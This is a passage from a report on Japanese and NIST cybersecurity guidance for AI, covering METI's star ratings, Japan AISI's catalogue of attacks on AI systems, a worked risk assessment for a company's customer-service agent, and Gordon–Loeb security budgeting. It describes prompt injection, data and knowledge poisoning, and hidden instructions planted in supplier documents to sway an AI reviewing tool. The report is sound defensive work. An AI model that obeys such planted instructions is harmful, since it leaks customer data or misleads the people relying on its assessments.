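| ★3 | Common attacks that use widely known vulnerabilities | Basic organisational measures and system defences | The company assesses itself and a security specialist confirms the result |
| ★4 | Attacks that could stop important supplies or expose highly sensitive information | Broader measures, including governance, supplier management and detection | An independent evaluation body |
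| ★5 (under discussion) | Advanced attacks, including unknown ones | Risk-based improvement and current best practice | An independent evaluation body |

The levels start at three because one and two stars belong to SECURITY ACTION, an older scheme in which companies declare their own commitment to security. IPA runs SCS evaluation under METI's supervision and registers the companies that obtain a star.

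METI sorts the requirements into seven categories. Six correspond to the CSF's Functions, and the seventh is supplier management, which NIST includes under Govern. For ★3, a company must assign responsibility for security, know its information assets and networks, manage accounts and passwords, install updates and prepare an incident procedure. For ★4, it must also report regularly to management, check the security of important partners, encrypt important stored data, analyse its logs and block malicious outgoing traffic. METI adds no incident-response requirements at ★4, which is surprising for a level meant for companies whose failure could halt other companies' production.

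METI suggests that a buyer ask for ★4 if an interruption at the supplier could unacceptably delay the buyer's important operations, or if an attack on the supplier could seriously affect the buyer's confidential information. Otherwise, the buyer asks for ★3. The welding robot can run for weeks without an update, so an interruption at the supplier would not cause an unacceptable delay. But the supplier holds images of parts for cars that are not yet on sale, so the factory should ask for ★4.

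None of the requirements in METI's overview mentions AI, although METI notes that the overview is not exhaustive. AI is covered only by general requirements. For instance, a factory that sends images to the supplier's cloud would have to list that cloud among the external information services it uses and agree on how to handle confidential information. The overview does not require testing a model or checking where its training data came from.

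The scheme also covers only a company's IT infrastructure. A supplier with four stars has a reasonably well-protected network, which makes an altered update less likely, but the rating does not assess the supplier's model or the factory's robot. In its January 2026 requirements for semiconductor manufacturers, METI addressed a similar gap by adding six items on factory systems to the 44 IT items it took from ★4. A buyer of AI could similarly ask for ★4 plus a few requirements of its own, such as notice before each retraining and a record of data sources.

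METI plans to launch ★3 and ★4 around the end of fiscal 2026 (March 2027), so no company can hold either rating yet. It aims for 20,000 companies within five years of the launch and 50,000 within ten. To keep costs down for smaller companies, METI is testing a support service with about a dozen or more IT vendors, who identify the requirements a company misses and help it meet them. The service could help a data-labelling firm with 15 employees whose largest customer asks for ★4.

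### Duties of software suppliers

METI and the National Cybersecurity Office have separate guidance for the software itself. METI's *Guidelines on the Roles Expected of Cyber Infrastructure Providers (draft)* (2025) define a "cyber infrastructure provider" as any business that develops, supplies or operates software, including cloud services, the software inside devices and software components of larger systems.

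METI's announcement of the draft does not mention AI, but most AI suppliers would fit the definition. A company that offers a language model over the internet supplies a cloud service, and the welding robot's model is part of the software inside a device. It is less clear whether a developer that only publishes model weights for download fits the definition, because the weights do nothing until someone else builds software around them.

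METI wrote the draft guidelines as domestic guidance on two provisions of Japan's Basic Act on Cybersecurity. The first calls on businesses to make their own efforts to ensure cybersecurity. The second, added in a July 2025 revision, requires providers of information systems to make reasonable efforts to support their users' security. This duty is weaker than a duty to achieve a result, but a customer can cite it when a supplier refuses to answer questions about security.

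METI sets out six groups of requirements. Suppliers should:

- develop, supply and operate software securely
- manage it over its whole life and be transparent about it
- deal quickly with remaining vulnerabilities
- provide the necessary people, processes and technology
- work closely with other suppliers and stakeholders

The sixth group is for customers, whose executives should manage the risk and buy and run software securely. Suppliers can use the accompanying checklists to review themselves and their contractors, and customers can use them to compare suppliers before buying.

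More specific items include a team that responds to vulnerabilities in the supplier's products and an assessment of the risks in software components, for which METI promotes software bills of materials. Both are useful for AI but need some adaptation for models. A supplier can usually patch a flaw in a conventional program, but if a language model follows instructions hidden in a document, the supplier may be able to make this rarer through training or filters and can seldom rule it out. An AI supplier should therefore tell customers which weaknesses remain after an update and how to limit the damage, for example by restricting what the model may do without approval.

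The comment period on the draft ended in December 2025, and as of March 2026 METI planned to publish the revised guidelines that month. For fiscal 2026, it also planned to study how to protect development environments, including against the risk that AI coding tools introduce vulnerabilities or leak sensitive information. That work would apply to any software company whose programmers use such tools, even if the company sells no AI.

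### The security principle in the AI Guidelines for Business

Japan's general guidance on AI is MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), which reached version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. It is non-binding and has ten common principles, from respect for people to innovation. Under the fifth, security, organisations should prevent unauthorised manipulation from changing or stopping an AI system's behaviour.

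Under the first part of the principle, organisations take reasonable measures, given the technology of the time, to maintain the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their AI systems. They should also check that the connections between systems are appropriate, and accept that they cannot remove every vulnerability. MIC and METI explain that tiny changes to a model's input may lead to unexpected decisions, which is the problem with the reflective tape on the bracket. Under the second part, organisations keep up with new methods of attack.

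MIC and METI then divide the duties among three roles.

| Role | In the robot example | Main security duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The company that trains the model | Build in security throughout development, control access to training data and follow new attacks at each step |
| AI provider | The manufacturer that builds the model into a robot and sells it | Build in security while providing the system, follow new attacks and deal with vulnerabilities |
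| AI business user | The factory | Follow the provider's security instructions and avoid entering confidential information improperly |

The roles describe activities, so one company can have several. If the factory retrains the model on its own images, it does part of the developer's work. MIC and METI expect users who retrain a model to try to keep it safe, which a manager who thinks of the factory only as a user could easily miss.

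The division is sensible because the developer can change the model and the factory cannot. But the factory's duties depend heavily on its provider. If the manufacturer supplies a two-line security notice, the factory can follow it fully and still have an unprotected robot. The factory should ask for proper instructions before it buys, and could reasonably base that request on the checklists for cyber infrastructure providers.

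The guidelines do not cover companies that only supply data. MIC and METI assume that those who develop, provide or use AI are responsible for the data they hold. If a data broker sells a developer a poisoned set of images, the developer is responsible for noticing. This keeps responsibility clear, but the broker often knows more about where the images came from. The developer therefore needs a contract that requires the broker to share that information.

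Version 1.2 also defines AI agents and "physical AI", which senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the real world through machinery, as the welding robot does. MIC and METI treat the loss of control over a robot as a matter of safety, which is a separate principle from security and has its own duties. A factory that assigns safety and security to different departments should make sure they talk to each other, because an attack could cause the same dangerous movement as a fault.

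MIC and METI's guidelines reproduce the G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems. The code calls for security controls over model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Developers should keep weights in a suitably secure environment with limited access and have a strong programme for detecting insider threats. According to the changes marked in the provisional English translation, the previous version said these developers "should comply with" the code, while the current one encourages them to refer to it. The guidelines were never binding, so the change has little legal effect, but a customer can no longer cite them as a clear statement that such a developer ought to follow the code.

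### The crosswalk with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), which the government set up within IPA in February 2024, studies how to evaluate AI safety and, with METI, runs the study group on the AI Guidelines for Business. According to MIC and METI, its work includes a crosswalk between the guidelines and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). A crosswalk matches the terms and contents of two documents, so a company that has documented its work under one can find the corresponding passages in the other.

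The crosswalk is useful for a Japanese company with American customers, but it is limited for security work. Both of its parts date from 2024, before versions 1.1 and 1.2 of the guidelines, so a company has to check newer passages itself. It also maps the guidelines to the AI RMF rather than the CSF, so the company still has to work out which CSF Subcategories would satisfy the security principle, perhaps with the help of NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile.

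### MIC's technical guideline

The AI Guidelines for Business, which METI shares with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), contain few technical details. MIC, not METI, supplied more in March 2026 with a guideline on technical measures for AI security. The AI Security Subcommittee under MIC's cybersecurity task force drafted it.

MIC's guideline gives examples of technical measures for developers and providers. According to METI's overview of Japanese AI guidance, it mainly deals with threats in which unauthorised manipulation leaks confidential information or changes or stops an AI system. It is therefore the closest Japanese counterpart to the control overlays that NIST plans in its COSAiS project, but its measures are not selected from an established control catalogue. An auditor could check whether a developer has taken a given measure, but would need another basis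 for deciding whether the developer has taken enough of them.

Business users are not among its main readers. METI noticed this gap when it sorted AI security into five areas in March 2026:

1. Protection against attacks that use AI
2. The use of AI for security
3. Security when a company uses AI, for example keeping sensitive information out of prompts
4. Security when programmers develop software with AI
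5. The security of AI itself, mainly from the developer's point of view

The first two areas correspond to Thwart and Defend in NIST's draft Profile, and the other three fall mostly under Secure. METI found that existing government guidelines mainly cover the last three areas but concentrate on developers and providers, with less guidance for companies that use agents. METI observed that many of these companies had introduced only partial technical solutions and had no proper system for assessing the risks.

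METI therefore planned to prepare a guideline on AI agents from fiscal 2026 onwards. It would describe common ways companies introduce agents, explain how to assess the risks of each, and give examples of measures to address them. The measures would cover the whole IT environment, including permissions, data protection and monitoring. That scope is right, because an agent does most of its damage through the mailboxes and databases it can reach. Until METI publishes the guideline, a company with an agent has to piece together advice that the ministries wrote mainly for its suppliers.

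### Japan AISI's catalogue of known attacks

The second edition of Japan AISI's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (April 2026) lists 12 types of attack, compiled from academic papers and other sources. It sorts them by the part of the system that the attacker mainly targets: training, the model, its input or its output. The last column shows which security properties an attack can damage, with C for confidentiality, I for integrity and A for availability.

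| Attack | What the attacker does | Main target | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Infers information about the model from its answers | Output | C |
| Training and reference information gathering | Infers what data the model learned from or looks up | Output | C |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model or the program that trains it | Training | C, I, A |
| Data poisoning | Adds harmful examples to the training data | Training | C, I, A |
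| Evasion | Crafts an input that the model misjudges | Input | I, A |
| Energy-latency | Sends inputs that take unusually long to process | Input | A |
| Prompt stealing | Works out the prompt behind an output | Output | C |
| Prompt injection | Plants instructions in text the model reads | Input | C, I, A |
| Code injection | Distributes a model that compromises the computer running it | Model | I |
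| Post-training model manipulation | Changes a finished model, for example by fine-tuning away its safeguards | Model | C, I |
| Side-channel | Uses access to memory or hardware to read or disturb the model | Model | C, I |
| Knowledge poisoning | Plants false information in documents the system consults | Input | I |

Code injection may do more damage than its single-letter label indicates, because an attacker who controls the computer can then steal data or shut the machine down.

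The catalogue has grown with the research. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), an earlier and more detailed paper from the institute, listed 11 types. It included Rowhammer, a way of changing data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The new edition replaces that entry with the broader category of side-channel attacks and adds knowledge poisoning. Many companies now connect language models to their own document collections, and an attacker who can edit one of those documents can influence the model's answers without changing its training data.

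Japan AISI also lists what an attacker must be able to do, such as send a very large number of queries, read the model's internal information or physically reach the device. This is probably the most practical part of the catalogue, because a company can use it to identify realistic attacks. The welding robot's model runs on a computer on the factory floor, so its supplier has to consider that a customer's employee or a visitor could reach the hardware and attempt a side-channel attack. A supplier that keeps its model in its own data centre has much less reason to worry about visitors. The factory should take evasion seriously, since researchers have demonstrated it against camera images and laser distance measurements.

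However, the catalogue records only published research. An attack that works in a paper may be rare in practice, and criminals do not publish their methods. A company should not treat the 12 types as equally likely or the list as complete.

Japan AISI recommends the catalogue for writing risk and attack scenarios for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The catalogue supplements the institute's guide to red teaming, last revised in March 2025. According to Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), this revision added detailed procedures and reports from a trial on a prototype system. The institute has also released an open-source tool for safety evaluations, a guidebook on data quality and, in January 2026, a book on responding to AI incidents. MIC's subcommittee used the catalogue's first edition as reference material at its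 first meeting, so the two ministries' advice on AI attacks is partly based on the same source.

### Theft of weights by ordinary intrusion

Japan AISI's catalogue covers only attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that exploit or tamper with its inputs and outputs. This includes an attack in which a rival submits thousands of images to the welding model and trains an imitation on the answers. The catalogue explicitly leaves out the theft of a model by someone who breaks in through a vulnerable network device, such as an unpatched router, although the supplier would lose at least as much if a rival stole the original.

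Japan AISI assumes that organisations already take measures against conventional attacks. For a Japanese company, those measures come from METI's management guidelines, the SCS requirements and the CSF, none of which has specific rules for model weights. The G7 code in the AI Guidelines for Business mentions weights but leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. NIST's SP 800-218A and RAND's security levels give more concrete advice on weights.

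A developer that plans its tests only from the Japanese catalogue would leave out stolen passwords, bribed employees and unpatched servers, which are among the most obvious ways to steal a model. It should also use RAND's list of theft methods.

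## A worked risk assessment and security policy using both frameworks

A company can cover both the CSF and METI's management guidelines in one risk assessment. The CSF's five-step Profile method sets the order of the work, and METI's ten directions help the company decide who does it and who pays.

This example uses an invented Japanese company that rents washing machines and refrigerators to a million households. Its customer-service agent runs on a language model licensed from and hosted by a foreign developer. The company fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 300,000 past customer conversations. The agent answers questions, reschedules deliveries, issues refunds of up to $200 and looks up customer records, which contain names, addresses and payment histories. All amounts below are in US dollars.

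### Scope and evidence

In step 1, the company limits the Profile to the agent and everything the agent can reach. The customer database is in scope even though another team runs it, because an attacker who misleads the agent would mostly want the data in it. The fine-tuning conversations, the agent's logs and the developer's service are in scope too. Payroll and the warehouse systems have a separate Profile. The company also writes down its assumptions. It cannot inspect the developer's servers, so it assumes the developer protects the model's weights. It also assumes the call centre could replace the agent for about four hours.

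In step 2, the CISO's team gathers the security policy, the developer's contract terms, the agent's permission settings, the last audit report and the company's answers to METI's check sheet. Under Direction 4, METI also asks companies to find out where their important information is stored and handled, including in external cloud services. The team does so and discovers that the developer still has a copy of the 300,000 conversations.

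The team also interviews staff. The security policy requires every account to follow least privilege, but an engineer remembers giving the agent a database account that could read every customer's record. He had meant to restrict it after the launch. If the team had read only the policy, it would have recorded PR.AA-05, the outcome on access permissions, as achieved.

### Drafting the Profiles with an AI model

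The team could have an AI model do some of the reading. NIST's draft *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026) covers using AI to check policies against the Govern Function, draft a Current Profile and draft a Target Profile. According to MeriTalk, NIST released the draft on 19 August 2026. The announcement, *Using AI for CSF 2.0 Analysis and Reporting* (2026), invited comments until 15 October.

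Each use comes with a sample prompt. For the Current Profile, the user uploads policies, audit findings and interview notes, and the model fills in the policies and practices columns of NIST's Profile template for every outcome. The prompt tells the model to rely only on the uploaded documents, cite them, and state when they do not address an outcome. The model marks practices as Strength, Partial or Gap where the interviews allow it. It then lists the practices it inferred from written procedures that nobody confirmed. This list is the most useful part for the rental company, because it would have included the least-privilege claim if the engineer had not spoken up.

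For the Target Profile, the model has to cite the requirement or risk behind each target and list any targets that need money, tools or staff the documents do not confirm. A company can practise on NIST's sample files about a fictional bank before it uploads its own files.

NIST warns that the examples are "not prescriptive assessment or assurance methodologies". A model-drafted Profile therefore does not show a customer or regulator that the company's controls work. NIST wants qualified staff to review the output before anyone bases a decision on it, and suggests comparing several tools' results. A comparison may expose an invented citation but will not expose a false statement in the security policy, since all the tools are given the same policy.

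NIST also suggests that AI can cut the first draft from weeks to hours, but gives no measurements. The estimate seems plausible for the reading and sorting. It does not include the time to check 106 entries or find the engineer.

The uploaded documents are sensitive. An attacker could use a risk register and penetration test reports together to decide where to start, so NIST advises checking how a tool stores data, whether the tool's provider trains on it and who has access. A supplier's report could also contain hidden instructions for the tool to rate the supplier favourably. The guide does not cover this risk, but a reviewer can reduce it by reading the supplier's evidence directly.

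### The gaps and the matching METI directions

In step 3, the company completes the Current and Target Profiles, and in step 4 it compares them. The table shows seven of the outcomes. It describes the current state in words because an engineer could not use a score on IPA's maturity scale to work out what to change.

| CSF outcome | Current state | Target | Gap | Action | Owner | METI direction |
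|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.SC-07: manage supplier risks throughout the relationship | Lawyers read the developer's terms once, before signing | A review every quarter and at each model change | Nobody would notice new terms or a new model | Negotiate advance notice of changes and keep a record of risks | Head of procurement | 9 |
| ID.AM-07: keep inventories of data | The inventory lists only the customer database | It also lists fine-tuning data and agent logs | Nobody knows whose details are in the 300,000 conversations | Catalogue the conversations and remove personal details | Data manager | 4 |
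| ID.RA-05: use threats, likelihoods and impacts to understand risk | One score for "AI risk" | A separate estimate for each kind of harm | The company cannot rank the risks | Estimate yearly probabilities and losses | CISO | 4 |
| PR.AA-05: manage access permissions | The agent can read every record | It can read only the signed-in customer's record | The database does not enforce a limit | Add a check for each conversation | Head of IT | 5 |
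| DE.CM-09: monitor hardware, software and their data | Logs show logins and server errors | Logs also show what the agent read and did | A leak would look like normal work | Extend the logs and add alerts | Security operations | 5 |
| RS.MA-01: carry out the incident plan with third parties | The plan mentions neither the agent nor the developer | Staff can stop the agent and reach the developer at any hour | Nobody has the authority or the phone number | Name an on-call manager and rehearse | Incident team leader | 7 |
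| RC.RP-03: check backups before restoring from them | Staff restore the latest backup | Staff test the data and the model first | A restored copy could still contain poisoned data | Keep older copies and a fixed set of test conversations | IT operations | 8 |

The developer hosts the model, so two of the targets depend on its cooperation. If the developer refuses to give notice of model changes, the company can run the same 200 test conversations every night and compare the answers. This would reveal many changes, but not the reasons for them. In that case, the company would change the target for GV.SC-07 to something it can achieve alone.

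ID.AM-07 matters more for this agent than for an ordinary program because a language model can sometimes repeat text from its training data. Deleting a name from the inventory, or even from the conversations, does not remove it from a model that has already learned it. The company may have to remove the personal details from the training data and then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model.

The last column needs some care because METI's check sheet still uses CSF 1.1 codes. Some matches follow directly from those codes, while others come only from comparing the contents.

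| CSF 2.0 outcome | METI's official link to CSF 1.1 | Status of the match |
|---|---|---|
| ID.RA-05 | ID.RA-5, under Direction 4 | Official for the old entry, which has almost the same code and subject |
| RS.MA-01 | RS.RP-1, under Direction 7 | Official for the old entry, which NIST merged into this one |
| GV.SC-07 | All of ID.SC, under Direction 9 | Official only for the whole Category, which NIST moved to Govern |
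| PR.AA-05 | All of PR.AC, under Direction 5 | Official only for the whole Category, which NIST renamed |
| ID.AM-07 | ID.AM-1 to ID.AM-5, under Direction 4 | Unofficial, because the outcome is new in version 2.0 |
| DE.CM-09 | DE.AE and DE.DP, under Direction 5 | Unofficial, because these codes cover other parts of detection |
| RC.RP-03 | RC.RP-1, under Direction 8 | Unofficial, because the outcome is new in version 2.0 |

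The links are not one to one either. For example, METI also lists ID.RA-5 under Direction 9, where it concerns supplier risks. A company that shows such a table to a business partner should mark the unofficial matches. It could use "Proposed" and "Derived", the labels NIST suggests for AI-assisted mappings that no expert has validated yet.

### Scoring two risks

The company has to decide which gaps to close first. The priorities in NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile are provisional and don't reflect what this agent can do, so the team compares two of the company's own risks instead.

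Fraudsters could persuade the agent that their appliances arrived broken and collect refunds. The team puts the probability of this happening within a year at 95 per cent and expects about 2,000 false refunds of $200 each, or $400,000. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the agent reveal other customers' records. The team puts the probability of this at 20 per cent a year and the loss at $50 million, or $50 per customer for notices, compensation and lost business.

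Many companies score such risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact and then multiply the two numbers. Suppose that the rental company uses this scale:

| Score | Likelihood within a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10% | Below $10,000 |
| 2 | 10–30% | $10,000–$100,000 |
| 3 | 30–60% | $100,000–$1 million |
| 4 | 60–90% | $1 million–$10 million |
| 5 | Above 90% | Above $10 million |

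The leak has an expected loss (probability times loss) of $10 million, about 26 times the $380,000 for the false refunds. But the scale ranks the refunds as the larger risk, because they score 5 × 3 = 15 and the leak scores 2 × 5 = 10.

The scale always ranks a risk with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 3 above one with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, even though the second has the larger expected loss. The first risk's expected loss can never exceed $1 million, while the second's is always more than that, because even 10 per cent of $10 million is $1 million. The ranking is wrong because each step in impact represents a tenfold increase in money, but multiplying the scores makes an impact of 5 count for less than twice as much as an impact of 3. The top level also has no upper limit, so a loss of $11 million and one of $500 million both get a 5.

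Estimating losses, as METI suggests under Direction 4, would reveal the error, and the estimates do not have to be precise. Even if the probability of a leak were only 1 per cent, its expected loss would be $500,000, still more than the expected loss from the refunds.

The company might still fix the refunds first, because an engineer could add a daily limit on the total amount the agent can refund in an afternoon, while the database work will take months. To decide what to fix first, the company needs to know how much work it would take to reduce each risk, as well as how large the risk is.

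### Turning a gap into a policy clause

The gap in PR.AA-05 is the main reason a leak could be so large. The company closes it with a clause in its security policy:

> The customer-service agent may read only the record of the customer who has signed in to the current conversation. The customer database must enforce this limit by refusing every other request from the agent. The head of IT reviews the agent's permissions every 30 days and before each change of model. Only the CISO may approve an exception. An exception lasts no longer than seven days, and the CISO records the reason for it.

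The second sentence is the most important because it has the database enforce the limit. If the limit were only in the agent's standing instructions, an attacker might get the model to ignore it. The database checks which customer has signed in and rejects requests for anyone else's record, whatever reason the agent gives.

The clause also makes PR.AA-05 testable. A tester signs in as one customer and asks for a neighbour's address, first openly and then through instructions hidden in a photograph of a broken refrigerator. The database must reject and log both requests. An auditor can check the dates set by the review period and the limit on exceptions. To follow METI's Direction 1, the company also has to explain the clause to its employees, starting with the customer-service staff because they will be the first to ask for exceptions.

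Some of those requests will be reasonable. The agent can no longer help customers with their accounts if they have forgotten their passwords, so more of them will telephone. The executives should estimate how many extra calls to expect before they approve the clause, because otherwise the company may keep renewing a seven-day exception all year.

The clause would not stop the false refunds, since a fraudster can sign in to a real account and lie about a real washing machine. It also would not protect a customer whose password someone has stolen, though the thief would get one record instead of a million.

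### How much to spend

The company still needs a budget for this work. NIST wants companies to weigh costs against benefits when they choose a Tier, but it does not explain how. *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2020) proposes filling this gap with a model that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002.

A company that uses the model first estimates L, the loss from a breach, and v, the probability of a breach within a period such as a year if it spends nothing more. Their product, vL, is the expected loss. The company then estimates S(z), the probability that remains after it spends an amount z on security, and chooses z to maximise

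[v − S(z)]L − z

The part in square brackets is the reduction in the probability of a breach. Multiplying it by L gives the expected saving, and subtracting z gives the net benefit.

For the leak, v is 0.2 and L is $50 million. Suppose S(z) = v/(z + 1), with z in millions of dollars, so the first million halves the probability and the second brings it to a third of its original value. The best amount to spend is where the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. This happens when vL/(z + 1)² = 1, so z = √(vL) − 1. Since vL is 10, the best z is √10 − 1, or about $2.16 million.

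| Spending | Probability of a leak | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 10% | $5 million | $6 million |
| $2.16 million | 6.3% | $3.16 million | $5.32 million |
| $3 million | 5% | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| $5 million | 3.3% | $1.67 million | $6.67 million |

Any budget between $1.5 million and $3 million keeps the total in the last column within $200,000 of the minimum, so the company does not have to spend exactly $2.16 million. This leeway is helpful because nobody has measured S(z) for this agent. Gordon and colleagues use a slightly different function in their example, v/(1 + z/2), which would give the rental company a budget of $2.47 million. The choice of function matters more when the curves differ in shape.

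The model also assumes that spending makes a breach less likely while L stays the same, but the policy clause mainly makes a breach smaller. The company can still use the formula if it treats S(z) × L as the remaining expected loss, whichever factor has fallen.

A bigger difficulty is that the model and METI's guidelines set the budget differently. Under METI's Direction 3, the budget depends on how much risk the company can accept. In the Gordon–Loeb model, the company stops spending when another dollar would reduce expected losses by less than a dollar, even if the remaining risk is high. At $2.16 million, the company would still face a leak about once every 16 years on average. If its executives would accept no more than a 2 per cent chance of a leak each year, it would need to spend $9 million, over four times as much.

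METI's approach is safer if a $50 million loss could bankrupt the company. The model treats a 20 per cent chance of losing $50 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $10 million, but very few executives would. The model is more useful for losses the company can comfortably absorb, because it helps prevent overspending on small risks.

### Choosing a Tier by cost and benefit

Gordon and colleagues also use the model to choose one of the CSF's four Tiers. A company should move up a Tier when the reduction in expected loss exceeds the extra cost. They assume for illustration that Tier 1 costs $0.1 million, Tier 2 $1 million, Tier 3 $3 million and Tier 4 $7 million. In their example, a firm with a 30 per cent chance of losing $72.6 million should spend $4.6 million, which puts it between Tiers 3 and 4. It should pay for Tier 4 only if that Tier brings at least $0.64 million in other benefits,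 such as contracts with partners who require it.

At the same prices, the rental company's $2.16 million falls between Tiers 2 and 3. Reaching Tier 3 would cost another $0.84 million and reduce the expected loss by $0.66 million. The company would have to expect about $0.18 million in new business to justify the extra spending, perhaps from a landlord who wants to furnish several hundred flats and asks about security first.

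The prices are the calculation's weak point, because NIST does not attach a cost to any Tier. The rental company could spend $3 million on software and stay at Tier 2 because its executives never read the reports. The calculation is still useful for a company that has actual quotes for the staff, audits and monitoring it would need.

### The 37 per cent rule and its exceptions

The model's best-known result is an upper limit on spending. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of S(z), the best z never exceeds 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss. The rental company's limit would be $3.68 million. *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (Maryland Smith Research, September 2026) announced a new paper by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou that recommends the same limit as a general guide for budgets against AI-driven attacks.

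*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved that the limit holds whenever S(z) is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. To prove this, let R be the expected loss that remains at the best level of spending, z. The last dollar saves exactly one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/R of the remaining risk. Each earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected loss vL was at least R × e^(z/R). With x = z/R, z/(vL) is at most x × e^(−x), which is never larger than 1/e.

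Log-convexity is a reasonable assumption for a company that can choose among many independent safeguards. The company buys the most cost-effective ones first, so each later purchase gives less protection for the money. With S(z) = v/(z + 1), the limit on optimal spending is even lower, at 25 per cent of the expected loss.

The assumption fails when a safeguard works only once it is complete, or nearly so. Gordon and Loeb left open whether 1/e was a universal limit. Hausken gave the first counterexamples, but his functions broke several of the model's original conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* then gave counterexamples that met those conditions. In his model, a company can remove a threat completely by spending an amount b, with S(z) = v(1 − z/b)^k. As z approaches b, each dollar removes a growing share of the remaining risk, so the company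 has less reason to stop early. When k is just above 2, the best spending can come close to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Willemson also showed that without a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, k can approach 1 and the best spending can approach 100 per cent.

Some later summaries overlook this. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that Baryshnikov proved the rule "in full generalization" in 2012, but Willemson's examples make that impossible unless the proof adds its own conditions. Gordon and colleagues more carefully write that Baryshnikov and Lelarge extended the result to a large array of functions.

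The rental company's database work may well be an exception to the 37 per cent rule. If the company adds the new check to only half of the systems through which the agent can reach customer records, an attacker will use the other half. Most of the benefit therefore comes at the end of the project, and a finance director who followed the rule and stopped the work at $3.68 million could waste nearly all of that money.

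Attackers can also respond to what the company does. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates the full model, in which the chance of a breach is the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds, with both fixed before the company invests. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) instead models an attacker who also decides how much to invest. In this version, a defender may find it worthwhile to spend as much as L, and the original model generally recommends spending too little. A million customer records are worth stealing, so the second version probably describes the leak better. The original suits threats that do not depend on who the victim is, such as automated scans for old software.

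*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the 37 per cent limit to AI agents. It recommends spending no more than about a third of the expected harm on reviewing, logging and stopping an agent's actions, and calls anything above that over-insurance. That is too strict, given the exceptions. The paper gives better advice on where to spend, noting that elaborate reviews of low-stakes actions are a poor use of money and that an organisation that cannot reconstruct what its agents did cannot estimate what its controls are worth. This gives the rental company a good reason to extend the logs under DE.CM-09 before it debates the rest of the budget.

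### Harm that falls on other people

The $50 million includes only what the rental company would lose. Criminals could use the stolen addresses and payment histories to defraud its customers, who might lose another $150 million that they never recover from the company. Counting this loss would raise L to $200 million and the best spending from $2.16 million to about $5.3 million, but a company that maximises its own net benefit has no reason to spend the difference.

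Lelarge found the same problem in networks where malware spreads between computers. Each company that protects itself also makes the others safer, but it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so companies invest too little. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, Gordon and his colleagues later extended their model to include harm to others and found that the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the company by at most 37 per cent of the expected harm to others.

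The gap could be far larger for the developer of the licensed model. If the theft of its weights would cost the world $5 billion, a hundred times the rental company's L, and v and S(z) are unchanged, the best amount to spend is √1,000 − 1, or about $30.6 million. But a developer that would bear only $50 million of the loss will spend $2.16 million, which leaves the world with an expected loss of $316 million a year. Spending another $28.5 million would reduce that to about $32 million. The amount needed in practice would probably be much higher, because $1 million will not halve a foreign intelligence service's chances of stealing the weights.

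A company can correct for this by calculating one budget from its own losses and another from everybody's, and showing both to its executives. They may not choose the higher budget, but they will know that they are also risking other people's money. Fines, compensation and the loss of customers after a leak bring the two budgets closer together, because they turn harm to others into a cost for the company.

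### Acting on the plan and updating it

In step 5, the company carries out the plan. It sets the daily limit on refunds in the first week, extends the logs in the first month and allows six months for the database work. Until the database work is finished, the agent answers general questions and passes requests about customer records to employees. This is expensive, but if the agent kept its old account, the company would accept the full risk of a leak for another six months.

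If no incident occurs, the finance director may ask what the company got for its money. Maryland Smith Research lists eight difficulties with security budgets, including that the savings from prevented attacks are invisible and that the finance chief often controls the money while the CISO answers for the result. The company can partly solve this by reporting test results that a finance director can judge, such as "Testers obtained 40 other customers' records in March and none in September."

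The company updates the Profile whenever the developer changes the model, the agent gets a new tool or an incident shows that an estimate was wrong. METI also advises companies to check periodically whether their measures have become formalities. The 30-day review of permissions could easily become one, since the head of IT may soon be approving the same list every month without reading it. The company could occasionally put a deliberately excessive permission on the list to test whether he still reads it.

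The budget estimates also need updating. Once testers confirm that the agent can open only one record per conversation, the expected loss from a leak should fall sharply. If it falls below $1 million a year, the best additional spending under the formula is zero. The company would still have to pay to maintain the existing controls, but it could move the rest of the money to the next risk on its list.

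## Planning for incidents that involve AI systems

The rental company's incident plan mentions neither its AI agent nor the developer that hosts the model. NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61 Revision 3, would help the company add the developer, because it covers suppliers. The guide would help less with the agent, because it mentions AI only once, in a list of other risks to consider when making decisions about an incident.

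### Incident response by CSF Function

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025) replaces NIST's 2012 guide with a Community Profile of CSF 2.0. In the 2012 edition, a separate team handled incidents in a four-phase cycle, because incidents were relatively rare and usually took a day or two to resolve. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition involves the whole organisation and all six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Staff share lessons through the Improvement Category of Identify as they learn them, even during the incident.

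The table shows how NIST matches the old phases to the Functions. The last column is an unofficial comparison with METI's ten directions.

| Phase in the 2012 edition | CSF 2.0 | METI direction |
|---|---|---|
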